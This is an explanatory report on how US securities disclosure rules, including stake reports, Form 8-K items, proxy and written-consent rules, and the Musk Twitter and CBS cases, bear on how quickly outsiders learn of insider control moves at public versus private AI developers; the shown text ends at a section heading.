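# How private status delays the disclosure of control moves at AI developers

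## Control moves, private companies and the time before outsiders learn

A control move is a step that changes who can direct a company, such as removing the chief executive, adding board seats, changing how many votes a share carries, or gathering enough votes to win an election of directors. When a company is listed on a US stock exchange, securities law often requires someone to disclose such a step publicly within days. Private companies, even large ones, mostly have no such obligation.

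The difference matters at AI developers because the people in charge decide which systems the company trains, how it tests them and who may use them. If a group of insiders can change who those people are without telling anyone, investors, staff, regulators and courts may not find out until the change is too hard to reverse. Private status seems to help such a group, but how much depends on which control moves the rules for public companies actually cover and how fast news gets out when no law requires disclosure.

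### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect the directors, usually once a year, and vote on a few large matters such as a merger or an amendment to the charter, the founding document that sets out what each class of shares may vote on. The directors form the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and normally decides which charter amendments to put to the shareholders. The officers, who are the chief executive, the finance chief and the other senior executives, handle almost everything else.

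Control can change without anyone buying the company. A board can dismiss a chief executive in one meeting. Shareholders with enough votes can replace the board, and a charter amendment that gives one class of shares more votes increases that class's influence over every later election. Some companies depart from this standard pattern. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders hold a majority of the vote for the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

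These powers come mainly from the law of the state where the company is incorporated, while federal securities law governs what the company must publish about their use. The two are independent, so a board's vote to dismiss a chief executive takes full legal effect even if nobody outside the room knows about it.

### What makes a company public

A public company must file regular and event reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets. A private company has no such duty, and neither size alone nor fame creates one. OpenAI is private, even though it reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

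Companies usually become public by registering shares with the SEC, selling them to the general public and listing them on an exchange. A company with enough shareholders can also come under the duty to report publicly without selling shares to the public or listing them. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on November 18, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to Anthropic (2026).

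A company can also sell shares without registering them if it sells only to a restricted group of buyers. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of unregistered shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A developer can raise large sums this way without going public, though investor demand is limited. OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

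What does a public company have to file? Regular reports come out on a schedule. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended on September 30, gives the number of shares in each of its two classes, about 8.2 billion of Class A and 5.3 billion of Class B. It also mentions that SpaceX is evaluating a combination with Tesla, Elon Musk's car maker, and that the two may or may not reach an agreement. A merger of that kind could change who directs both companies, so anyone who reads the filing has notice of a possible control move before it happens. (Whether the filing was the first public word of the idea is a separate matter.)

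Regular reports are too slow to be much of a safeguard on their own. If a control move happens in the first days of a quarter, the quarterly report may appear more than four months later. Event reports remove most of that delay because the company must file one soon after certain kinds of events.

Forced disclosure means publication that the law requires by a deadline, so leaks and voluntary announcements don't count. The trigger is the event that starts the deadline, such as a director's resignation or a purchase that takes a holder past 5% of a class of shares. A rule with a short deadline can still miss most control moves if its trigger is narrow, so the trigger deserves at least as much attention as the length of the deadline.

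### From first agreement to point of no return

An insider coalition is a group of directors, executives, founders or staff who agree to act together to gain or keep control. The term is neutral and covers both directors who join forces to remove a dishonest chief executive and founders who pool their votes to stop a board from doing its job.

Four moments mark the course of a control move:

- **First agreement (A).** The members of the coalition settle on acting together.
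- **Legal act (L).** The board votes, the shareholders sign a written consent, or the company files a new charter.
- **Public knowledge (K).** People outside the coalition learn of the move.
- **Point of no return (N).** Outsiders can no longer stop the move or change it.

A always comes before L, but K and N can fall almost anywhere after A. K can come before the legal act if there is a leak. N may coincide with the legal act or come months later, when new directors have signed contracts and key staff have left.

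The concealment period runs from A to K. Its usable part is the stretch in which outsiders, had they known, could still have done something, and it ends at K or at N, whichever comes first:

concealment period = K − A

usable concealment period = min(K, N) − A

Suppose that all four directors of a private AI developer agree on day 0 to create three new board seats and fill them with allies before investors can elect a majority of their own. They sign the resolution on day 19. On day 34 the enlarged board issues the coalition new shares that carry most of the votes. Assume for simplicity that nobody can undo this afterwards. A newspaper reports the story on day 70. The concealment period is therefore 70 days, but the usable part is only the 34 days before the shares are issued.

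If the same company were public and had to report new directors within four business days, the report would appear by day 25. The concealment period would be 45 days shorter, but its usable part would shrink only from 34 days to 25. The only practical gain would be those nine days, during which investors could go to court before the new shares exist. If the resolution of day 19 had itself been irreversible, forced disclosure would still have shortened the concealment period by 45 days, but it would not have shortened the usable part.

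An outvoted director or a large investor may know about a control move weeks before the public does, so anyone measuring the delay has to specify whose knowledge counts. The date the public learns is the natural default, because only then can everyone who has some means of responding use it. The point at which a control move becomes irreversible is even harder to date, because courts can undo some corporate acts long afterwards and reversal usually grows more difficult week by week.

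### The argument in four premises

The case against private status rests on four claims:

1. Public companies must reveal control moves quickly.
2. That duty extends to moves by insiders, and not only to bids by outsiders.
3. Private AI developers have no equivalent duty.
4. Nothing else reveals the moves as fast.

If all four hold, private status lengthens the concealment period.

Let F be the day forced disclosure would make a given move public, and R the day the news would come out some other way, such as through a leak, a lawsuit or a voluntary announcement. The public learns of the move on the earlier of F and R if the company is public, and on R if it is private and has no duty to publish. Private status therefore gives the coalition R − F extra days when R is later than F, and none otherwise.

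Each premise supports one part of that subtraction. The first makes F early. Without the second, there may be no F at all for the moves that matter here, because a founder who already has most of the votes does not need to buy any shares, and a rule triggered by purchases would never apply. The third is that private developers have no F of their own under some other law. The fourth puts R well after F, and it is the most vulnerable of the four because a single employee can make it false by telling a reporter.

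The subtraction also makes the doubtful assumption that R would be the same day at a public and a private company. Analysts and short sellers look for this sort of news at listed companies, which probably makes R earlier. If so, the simple formula understates the effect of private status. But executives of a listed company also have strong legal reasons to keep market-moving plans to themselves, which tends to make R later.

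The premises can also hold for one control move and fail for another. When a board dismisses a chief executive, the whole staff notices within a day or so, so R can hardly be later than F. An agreement among four founders to vote together gives the staff nothing to notice. Private status could add almost no time in the first case and years in the second, so a single figure for the delay would mean little.

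Even if the conclusion is true, it also does not establish that private status makes a takeover by insiders more likely to succeed. The conclusion concerns the whole concealment period, but success depends on the usable part of it. In the invented example, 36 of the 45 extra days made no difference to anyone's power to respond.

### Which AI developers are public

The third premise applies to fewer companies than it did at the start of 2026. SpaceX, which had recently merged with Musk's AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in its initial public offering (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Its shares began trading on June 12 (Ruwitch, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, 2026). Anthropic held a larger offering in November, and the market briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares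 jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

OpenAI remained private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The company had filed a confidential draft registration in June, and by December it expected to list in the first half of 2027. Until then, it is by far the largest private developer.

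Two much smaller US developers, both led by former OpenAI executives, are also private. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab was negotiating with investors for $1 billion or more, on terms that valued the company at no less than $40 billion without the new money, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion*.

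| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public | On Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, according to Anthropic |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Public | On Nasdaq since June 12, 2026; SpaceX files quarterly reports |
| Google | Public | Through its parent, Alphabet; on Nasdaq since 2004 |
| Meta | Public | On Nasdaq since 2012 |
| Microsoft | Public | On Nasdaq since 1986 |
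| Amazon | Public | On Nasdaq since 1997 |
| OpenAI | Private | Expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private | A startup with $7 billion raised, according to Globes |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Private | Seeking money from private investors, according to The Information |
| Mistral | Private | French; no US listing |
| DeepSeek | Private | Chinese; no US listing |
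| Moonshot | Private | Chinese; no US listing |

For the last three companies, "private" means only that they don't have to file reports with the SEC. If one of them listed in Paris or Hong Kong, it would have disclosure duties under local law but would still be "private" in this sense.

When an AI laboratory is part of a public company, the duty to report belongs to the company, not the laboratory. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and overtook that of Starlink, its satellite internet service. Although AI is a major part of SpaceX's business, a change in who runs xAI day to day is not automatically a change among SpaceX's directors or top officers. The same is true of the AI divisions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. At Anthropic, the laboratory and the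 listed company are the same, so the reporting duties fall directly on the people who decide what it builds.

Much of what outsiders know about the ownership of private companies comes from what someone chose to tell them. The Thinking Machines figures came from an unnamed person with knowledge of the fundraising. In July 2026 Nvidia took a stake in Safe Superintelligence that *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) called substantial. Buying more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares starts a deadline for a public filing, but buying a stake of any size in Safe Superintelligence does not.

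## Who must report a large stake, and how fast

The 5% deadline comes from Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1968 so that investors would learn when someone was gathering enough shares to change or influence control of a company. Section 13(g), added later, covers large holders whom Section 13(d) does not, such as people who got all their shares before the company went public.

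Both sections apply to any person who beneficially owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares that a company has registered with the SEC, so they do not cover stakes in private companies.

### What counts towards the 5%

A beneficial owner is anyone who can vote or sell a share, or direct its voting or sale, even if the share is registered in someone else's name. If a founder moves shares into a trust but remains the trustee, the shares still count as the founder's. According to AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds, a person is also a beneficial owner if they have the right to acquire voting or investment power over a share within 60 days, or at any time if they aren't passive.

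Contracts that pay out according to the share price but carry no votes are harder to classify. In *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), the release that set the current deadlines, the SEC dropped a plan to treat some holders of these contracts as beneficial owners and instead explained when the existing rules might already do so.

The threshold is a percentage, so it is very high in dollars at the largest companies. At a company worth $2 trillion, 5% of the shares costs about $100 billion. An outsider could hold $90 billion of stock and press for new directors without filing under Section 13(d), although large investment managers must list their holdings every quarter on a separate form. At companies of this size, the rule is more likely to apply to existing holders who combine their stakes than to a newcomer who builds a 5% stake.

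### The long form and the short form

A holder who may seek control has to file Schedule 13D, the long form. It identifies the buyer, the source of the money, recent trades and any contracts that concern the shares. In Item 4, the most important part for control, the holder must describe any plans to buy more shares, merge the company, sell major assets, change the board or management, or amend the charter in a way that could block a takeover. A 13D can therefore reveal a control move well before it takes legal effect.

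A holder only has to disclose plans that exist, so a filing may describe none. The SEC's *Supplemental data and analysis on certain economic effects of proposed amendments* (2023) reports that staff economists who checked filings by hand found many that gave investment as the purpose and set out no plans or proposals.

Schedule 13G, the short form, doesn't require holders to explain their plans. Most who use it are institutions such as banks and investment funds, or other passive investors with less than 20%. These investors must not hold the shares with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control. The SEC judges this case by case, but it considers that most campaigns for a contested election of directors or a sale of the company clearly fail the test. A holder who stops being passive has five business days to switch to the long form.

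Before the 2023 amendments, the first 13D was due ten calendar days after the holder crossed 5%, and updates were due "promptly". The current deadlines are tighter and more exact:

| Who reports | Form | First report due | Updates due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder of more than 5% who may seek control | 13D | Five business days after crossing 5% | Two business days after a material change |
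| Passive investor with less than 20% | 13G | Five business days after crossing 5% | 45 days after the end of a quarter with a material change; two business days after passing 10% |
| Bank, fund or similar institution with no control purpose | 13G | 45 days after the end of the quarter; five business days after month-end if above 10% | 45 days after the end of a quarter with a material change; five business days after the month in which it passes 10% |
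| Holder exempt from Section 13(d), for example because all the shares predate registration | 13G | 45 days after the end of the quarter | 45 days after the end of a quarter with a material change |
| Director, officer or holder of more than 10% | Forms 3 and 4 | When the company's registration takes effect, or ten days after becoming an insider | Two business days after a trade |

In the UK, anyone who reaches 3% of the votes in a UK company must notify the company within two trading days, and must do so again at each further percentage point. EU law sets the first threshold at 5% and further ones from 10% to 75%, and allows up to four trading days, though member states may set stricter rules.

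The exempt holders matter at newly listed AI developers. Suppose an early investor held 6% of a registered class of voting shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026 and has bought nothing since. The first 13G is due 45 days after the quarter ended on December 31. That day is Sunday, February 14, 2027, and the Monday is a federal holiday, so the deadline moves to February 16, almost three months after the listing. The prospectus will already have given the size of the stake, so the delay conceals little at first. But the exemption depends on how the holder got the shares, not on what the holder intends to do with them, so it can cover a founder who runs the company.

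### When several holders become a group

The law treats two or more holders as a single person, called a group, and adds up their stakes when they act together "for the purpose of acquiring, holding, or disposing of securities of an issuer". Otherwise, allies could avoid the 5% threshold by each holding 4%. The SEC reads "holding" to include voting, so an agreement to vote the same way can create a group even if nobody buys a share.

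An informal, unwritten arrangement is enough to form a group. Courts have inferred groups from coordinated purchases, strategy meetings with lawyers and attempts to recruit other holders. Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove that a group exists, so two funds that dislike the same chief executive and vote against the board aren't a group if each decided independently.

Some commenters feared that a broad definition of a group would stop shareholders from speaking to each other, and the SEC responded with examples. Shareholders don't form a group merely by discussing the company, meeting its managers together, jointly submitting a non-binding proposal or announcing how they will vote. But a voting agreement, or a proxy that a holder can't take back, shows an arrangement to act in concert. A group can also form if a large holder tells others about a coming 13D filing so that they will buy,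 and they then do.

Suppose three investors each hold 2% of a listed AI developer. In February 2027 they talk several times about its board, and none of them has to report anything. On Monday, March 1, they agree to vote together to replace most of the directors. SEC rules treat a group as acquiring all its members' shares on the day they agree, so the group owns 6% and has a duty to report from that Monday, even though nobody has traded. It has five business days, starting on Tuesday, March 2, so it must file by 10 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, March 8. First agreement (A) is on March 1 and public knowledge (K) comes by March 8, so the concealment period is at most seven days.

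On Wednesday, March 10, a fourth investor with 2% joins the group. A change of 1% or more of the class counts as material, so the group has until Friday, March 12, to amend its filing.

If the original three instead hold 1.6% each, their agreement covers 4.8% of the class and starts no deadline. The duty to report arises only if a member later buys enough to take the total past 5%, because the law attributes to a group whatever its members acquire after it forms, except through transfers between members. Until then, Section 13(d) does not require them to disclose the agreement.

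The trigger is unusually early because it can occur at the first agreement, before any board resolution or vote. But only the members know when they agreed. If they later say that March 1 was just another conversation and that they agreed on March 22, an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise without their messages.

### Insiders' own trades

Section 16 of the same Act covers directors and officers, however few shares they own, and anyone who beneficially owns more than 10% of a registered class of shares. They report their holdings once on Form 3 and then report most purchases and sales on Form 4 within two business days. A finance chief who sells a few thousand shares therefore has less time to disclose the sale than an outside investor has to disclose buying 5% of the company.

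Form 4 is a good record of who owns what but a poor way to detect control moves, because only a transaction triggers a filing. Two directors who promise each other their votes don't have to file, because they haven't traded anything. The form also doesn't cover the appointment or removal of a director, which the company reports under separate rules. But if a group's combined stake passes 10%, each member becomes subject to Section 16 and has to report later trades.

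### What buyers do before they file

*Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2013) examines about 2,000 Schedule 13Ds filed from 1994 to 2007 by activist hedge funds, which buy stakes in companies to press for changes. It compares the day each fund crossed 5% with the day the fund filed. The law then allowed ten calendar days between the two.

About 45% of the funds filed on days 8 to 10, and only 16.5% filed within three days. Around 10% filed late, based on a deadline of ten business days to allow for funds that may have misread the rule. Under the rule's actual deadline of ten calendar days, more than 20% were late.

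Waiting doesn't seem to have produced bigger stakes. The median stake at filing was 6.3% overall, 6.2% for funds that waited 8 to 10 days, and 7.4% for those that filed within a day. Bebchuk and colleagues also compared each company's trading volume with its usual level over an earlier 200-day period. On the day a fund crossed 5%, volume was about 400% above normal, and the excess was much smaller afterwards. This suggests that most funds bought nearly everything they wanted by the next day and then waited, though volume is indirect evidence because it includes everyone else's trades.

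The SEC's economists used newer data and instead measured how much the share price moved in the days that a shorter deadline would remove. They collected 15,724 first 13Ds from 2011 to 2021 and sorted them by whether they contained a table of trades. About a fifth did, and the SEC staff treated these as likely activist campaigns. Most of the others reported shares acquired through events such as mergers, stock offerings and pay awards.

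The SEC took the 534 filings from likely campaigns that had used the full ten days and had usable price data, and measured each company's return against the market's. The new deadline of five business days falls at about day seven. Between that day and the day after the filing, the shares gained roughly 3% more than the market. The SEC concluded that the filings contained news that buyers and sellers didn't yet have. In a parallel test of 1,492 of the other filings, prices moved little in those days. They had mostly reacted when the holder crossed 5%, possibly because the company had already announced the merger or other event.

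The 3% figure is probably too high for a typical campaign, because the 534 filings behind it were only 21% of the campaign filings with price data, and all came from buyers who used the full ten days. Bebchuk and colleagues had found that funds wait longer when the price reacts more to news of their stake, so the sample likely overrepresents campaigns with large price reactions. The time saved is also modest. The SEC expected the market to get the news up to three days earlier in about 122 campaigns a year.

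Neither study measured control moves as such, but the staff's data include the size of activists' stakes. In 2021, 18 prominent activists made 46 first filings, with a median stake of 6.6%. An activist can't replace a board alone with 6.6% of the votes, so they have to win over other shareholders and will usually become visible before anything irreversible happens, with or without a 13D. Insiders who already hold most of the votes don't need to campaign publicly.

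### The argument for a longer delay

An activist makes much of its profit on shares it buys before the price rises. Bebchuk and colleagues argued that faster disclosure would cut this profit and lead to fewer campaigns, and that managers who fear campaigns less will run their companies less well. Other shareholders would lose too. In the study's sample, the target's shares beat the market by about 6% from 20 days before the activist crossed 5% to 20 days after.

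Early disclosure also warns the directors, who can respond with a poison pill, a plan that lets all other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once anyone's stake passes a set percentage. This makes it ruinously expensive to go further. Of 805 companies with a pill, 76% had set the trigger at 15% or lower. A short reporting deadline could therefore protect managers from their shareholders. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce refused to support the 2023 amendments, which in her view still rested on "flawed economics" (Peirce, in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on Final Rules Regarding Beneficial Ownership*).

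Supporters of fast disclosure reply that the activist gains at the expense of people who sell in those days without knowing what the buyer knows. Some of the profit also goes to people who did none of the work. *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* identified institutional investors that appeared to know about activists' 13Ds before the public did. In *Do Managers Exploit Private Information about Their Firm's Investor Base?*, Zeng found that company insiders bought unusually often, and sold unusually rarely, in the days before such a filing. The SEC accepted that some of these early buyers may help a campaign succeed, because they have votes and are friendly to the activist.

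The strongest evidence against a long delay may come from those who defend it. If funds do most of their buying on the day they cross 5% and the day after, a deadline of five business days barely reduces what they can buy before disclosing. The objection to a shorter deadline had more force against the proposal that Bebchuk and colleagues were answering, a law firm's petition for a one-day deadline.

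This debate is mainly about prices and incentives. For someone worried about who controls an AI developer, though, the rule's main effect is to warn directors. A few days' warning could help a careful board hold off a reckless buyer or help a negligent board entrench itself.

### Musk's late Twitter filing

In 2022, Elon Musk missed the deadline to report his stake in Twitter by eleven days. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026), his trust began buying shares on January 31, with instructions to its broker to stay below 5%. On March 8, Musk's wealth manager told the broker to keep buying, and the trust crossed 5% on Monday, March 14. Under the ten-day rule of the time, the report was due on March 24, but Musk filed it on April 4. Under the current rule, it would have been due on March 21.

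Twitter's directors learned of the stake before the public did. On March 27 Musk told one of them that he owned at least 7%, and on March 31 he told others that he was considering buying the whole company, among other options. But he first filed a 13G, the form for holders who do not intend to influence control. The next day he replaced it with a 13D and disclosed that he had accepted a board seat.

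Twitter's shares rose 27% on April 4, to $49.97. Between the missed deadline and that day, the trust had bought about 13.2 million shares for slightly over $500 million, or roughly $39 each. At the April 4 closing price, those shares would have cost about $144 million more. That is close to the SEC's estimate that Musk saved $150 million.

The SEC sued in January 2025 and settled sixteen months later for a penalty of $1.5 million, about 1% of the estimated gain. The SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026) states that the trust paid without admitting or denying the allegations, and that the agency agreed to drop its case against Musk personally. The agency also gave up its demand that he repay the $150 million. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026) reports that Musk's attorney had said the agency first asked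 for more than $200 million.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on July 8, 2026, despite what she called "serious misgivings" (Gerut (2026), *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*). The SEC told her that the penalty was the largest ever for this type of violation and that the agency had not historically recovered profits in such cases, and it cited the risk and cost of further litigation (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’* (2026)). In a separate lawsuit, a San Francisco jury had found Musk liable in March for defrauding Twitter shareholders after he announced the buyout, but that verdict did not concern the late filing (KTVU, *Elon Musk hit with $1.5M fine in Twitter disclosures settlement*).

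The delay cost shareholders who sold during it a lot of money, but it probably didn't decide who controlled Twitter. Musk held about 9% when he filed, and the board still had time to adopt a poison pill on April 15. It chose to accept his offer ten days later. The point of no return (N) therefore came well after public knowledge (K).

A buyer closer to control could gain more from the same eleven days, and a $1.5 million fine would hardly matter to anyone able to buy 5% of a large AI developer. By the SEC's count, about 29% of first 13Ds missed the old ten-day deadline, though many of these concerned mergers and similar events that were already public. F, the day forced disclosure makes a move public, is therefore sometimes later than the legal deadline, and it could be much later for a holder willing to pay the penalty.

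## Reports of boardroom changes and the rules for shareholder votes

Stake reports track shares, so they don't show control moves in which nobody buys or pools shares. When the board of a listed company dismisses the chief executive, appoints a director or rewrites the bylaws, the company has to tell the public, usually afterward. The rules on shareholder votes, however, can force someone to publish a plan weeks before it takes effect.

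### The four-day report

US public companies report important events on Form 8-K, which they file on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The form sorts events into numbered items, and companies have four business days to report most of them. The count starts on the first business day after the event, according to *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. Without holidays, a company must report a Monday event by Friday and a Tuesday event by the following Monday, so the deadline falls four to six calendar days after the event. If a board dismisses its chief executive on Friday, January 15, 2027, the report is due on Friday, January 22, because the Monday in between is a federal holiday.

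A company that files its quarterly or annual report within those four days can usually disclose the news there instead, according to the SEC (2017). The deadline is the same, but readers can more easily overlook the news there.

The four-day deadline dates from 2004. Congress had called for "real-time" disclosure after a series of accounting scandals, and the SEC responded by adding eight new items to Form 8-K and shortening the deadline for most items (Posner, 2004, *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules*).

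### What the reports contain

Item 5.01 covers a change in control. SEC rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means. The company must identify the new owners and their percentage of the votes, as MDF Law's *How to Read and Understand a SEC Form 8-K as a Shareholder* explains. It must also describe the transaction, the price, the source of the money and any understanding between the old and new controllers about electing directors. It can leave out the name of a bank that made an ordinary loan for the purchase if the buyer asks for confidentiality.

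The duty arises only once the board, one of its committees or an authorized officer knows that control has changed. The form doesn't set a percentage of votes that counts as control. Someone who passes 50% has clearly taken control, but the company itself has to judge whether a holder with 35% has done so.

Item 5.02 covers directors and top officers. A company must report the departure of its chief executive, president, finance chief, chief accounting officer, chief operating officer or any other "named executive officer", a category that includes the three best-paid executives after the chief executive and finance chief. It must give the date of the departure but doesn't have to give a reason. If an officer or director resigns, the deadline runs from the day they give notice, not their last day at work.

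If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must briefly describe the disagreement in its filing. It must give the director a copy of the description by the day it files. If the director writes a letter in response, the company must file the letter within two business days.

If the board of a listed AI developer dismisses its chief executive for refusing to release a model that failed a safety test, the company can leave the reason out of its report. If a director then resigns over the same dispute, the company has to describe the dispute when it reports the resignation.

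Item 5.02 also covers new directors and top officers. When a director joins the board other than by a vote at a shareholders' meeting, the company must disclose any arrangement behind the choice and name the other people involved. Under this rule, the public would learn within days if Anthropic's trust put someone new on the board between meetings. For new top officers, the company can delay the report until it announces the appointment otherwise, so it may have to disclose its chief executive's departure before it has to name the successor.

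Item 5.03 covers changes to the charter or bylaws that the company hasn't already disclosed in a proxy statement. Bylaws are internal rules on matters such as the number of directors, who can call a shareholders' meeting and how early a challenger must name candidates. Many boards can change them without shareholder approval. The company has to describe the new provision and the one it replaces, give the effective date and attach the text, but doesn't have to explain why it made the change.

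Some charters also let the board create new classes of preferred shares and set their voting rights. The document that creates a class becomes part of the charter, so the company reports it under Item 5.03. It reports large private sales of the shares under Item 3.02. In the invented example of the four directors, these reports would have come too late, because nobody could undo the issue of the decisive shares.

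### Proxies and contested votes

A proxy is authority to vote someone else's shares. Few shareholders attend meetings in person, so the company and anyone who wants to defeat its candidates ask them for proxies in advance. The *Federal Proxy Rules* in the Code of Federal Regulations define the term more broadly to include consents and other authorizations, and a proxy can even take the form of a failure to object.

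Anyone who seeks proxies must normally give shareholders a proxy statement. For an election, it must describe each candidate's background, dealings with the company and any arrangement behind the candidacy. The company's statement must also list the holdings of directors, top officers and holders of more than 5%. In a contest, each side must disclose who is behind its campaign, who is paying for it and what shares they have traded in the past two years. For a charter amendment, the statement must give the reasons for the change and its general effect.

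Rule 14a-6 (*§ 240.14a-6* of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires the company or challenger to file a public preliminary proxy statement at least ten calendar days before sending out the final one. Companies can skip this step for an annual meeting that deals only with routine matters, such as an uncontested election, the choice of auditor and votes on pay. Charter amendments aren't on the list of routine matters. Companies also lose the exemption if their proxy statement mentions a rival campaign.

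At a Delaware company, shareholders must also get at least ten days' notice of a meeting. If the company files a preliminary statement about a charter amendment on day 1, it can send the final version on day 11 and hold the vote on day 21 at the earliest. This gives the public about 20 days to read the proposal and organize against it. The period is usually longer because the company needs time to collect votes.

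Merger filings can be an exception. A company may keep its preliminary statement confidential until the final version is ready, but only if the parties have said very little about the deal in public. Signing a merger agreement usually starts a separate four-day disclosure deadline under Item 1.01, so confidential filing rarely keeps the deal itself secret.

The SEC (2021) set a separate timetable for contested elections when it required both sides to list all candidates on their proxy cards. The challenger must give the company its candidates' names at least 60 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. It must also seek votes from holders of at least 67% of the voting power and file its final proxy statement at least 25 days before the meeting, or within five days of the company's if that is later. The 60-day notice goes to the company, not the public, so directors can know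 about a challenge several weeks before most shareholders do.

Shareholders can also campaign without collecting proxies, for example by urging others to vote against a director. Those who own more than $5 million of the company's shares and campaign in writing generally have to send the SEC a "notice of exempt solicitation" with the material within three days. Speeches and press releases don't require a notice. At a company worth $2 trillion, $5 million is 0.00025% of the shares, so this rule covers many campaigners who are far below the 5% threshold for stake reports.

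### Control by written consent

Delaware law lets shareholders act without a meeting if the holders of enough votes sign written consents and the charter doesn't forbid it. Their decision takes effect when the company receives the consents, so a majority holder could rewrite the bylaws within hours.

Rule 14c-2 in the Code of Federal Regulations seems to prevent such surprises. The company must send an information statement on Schedule 14C to shareholders whose consent it hasn't sought, at least 20 calendar days before the action can take place. *§ 240.14c-5* adds a preliminary filing ten days before the company sends the final version. Together, they should give the public about 30 days' warning.

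A dispute at the broadcaster CBS in 2018 showed the limits of this rule. National Amusements owned about 80% of the voting shares and wanted CBS to consider merging with Viacom, which it also controlled. On May 13, a committee of independent CBS directors called a board meeting for May 17 to vote on a special dividend of voting shares, which would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes to about 20%. On May 16, National Amusements signed a written consent that changed the bylaws to require 90% of the directors to approve any dividend. Three of the 14 directors had ties to National Amusements, so the other 11 could no longer pass the dividend alone. CBS learned of the change only when it received the signed papers.

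CBS argued that the new bylaws couldn't take effect until 20 days after it sent out an information statement. The SEC's staff replied that they were "unable to agree" but gave no reasons. *Lessons From the CBS-NAI Dispute* (Lewkow, Tiger and Ho, 2018) suggests that the rule covers only action in which the company is involved. Their law firm acted for National Amusements, so this is the winning side's reading, and the dispute ended in a settlement. But an older case is consistent with that reading. On April 30, 2013, an investor delivered consents that changed the bylaws of the financial firm Gleacher. Gleacher reported this on Form 8-K on May 6, the last permitted day. It filed its information statement on May 17, 17 days after the bylaws changed, although the statement is supposed to come at least 20 days before such a change.

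The 20-day wait therefore protects shareholders when a board collects consents from a few large holders, but probably not when a majority holder acts alone. If the majority holder is also the chief executive, the two sides may well disagree about whether the company was involved. Lewkow and colleagues accept that the staff might decide differently if managers or directors had taken part.

Someone who lacks a majority may still avoid publishing a proxy statement, because a person who isn't acting for the company can ask up to ten shareholders for their votes without one. At a company where the founders and a few early investors hold most of the votes, ten people may be enough to decide an election. But if they reach an agreement, they may form a group and have to file a stake report.

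### A new majority after a share purchase

A buyer of a large block of shares sometimes wants the seller's directors to resign and be replaced without an election. If the new directors will make up a majority of the board, Rule 14f-1 (*Change in majority of directors* in the Code of Federal Regulations) requires the company to file and send shareholders much the same information about them that a proxy statement would give about candidates. The company must do this at least ten days before any of them takes office.

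The rule applies only if new directors join the board under an arrangement with someone acquiring shares in a deal covered by the rules on large stakes or tender offers (public offers to buy shares from all holders). In the invented example, the coalition added three allies to a board of four. The newcomers weren't a majority and nobody had bought any shares, so a public company wouldn't have had to give this notice. The rule also wouldn't apply if Anthropic's trust replaced all four of its directors at once, since the trust would be using powers it already has.

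### Warnings and reports compared

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Before or after the act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary proxy statement | Contested elections, charter amendments, mergers and other votes that aren't routine | Ten calendar days before the final statement goes out | Before |
| Final proxy statement | Requests for proxies, unless an exemption applies | By the day it goes to shareholders | Before |
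| Challenger's final proxy statement | Contested elections | 25 calendar days before the meeting, or five days after the company's statement if later | Before |
| Schedule 14C information statement | Written consents in which the company is involved | 20 calendar days before the action, with a preliminary version ten days before the company sends the final one | Before |
| Rule 14f-1 notice | A new board majority under an arrangement with a buyer of shares | Ten days before any of the new directors takes office | Before |
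| Form 8-K, Item 5.01 | A change in control | Four business days | After |
| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | Departures and arrivals of directors and top officers | Four business days, though news of a new officer can wait for the company's own announcement | After |
| Form 8-K, Item 5.03 | Charter and bylaw changes that no proxy statement has disclosed | Four business days | After |

Outsiders get advance warning mostly when the people behind a move need other shareholders' votes. A coalition that needs those votes must usually publish its plan weeks in advance, but one that already controls the board can dismiss the chief executive, add seats or change the bylaws and report it afterward, within about a week.

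A report that comes after the legal act (L) still helps if outsiders can reverse the move, as they often can when a board has added seats or dismissed someone. It comes too late if the act is also the point of no return (N).

### Hewlett-Packard's missing reason

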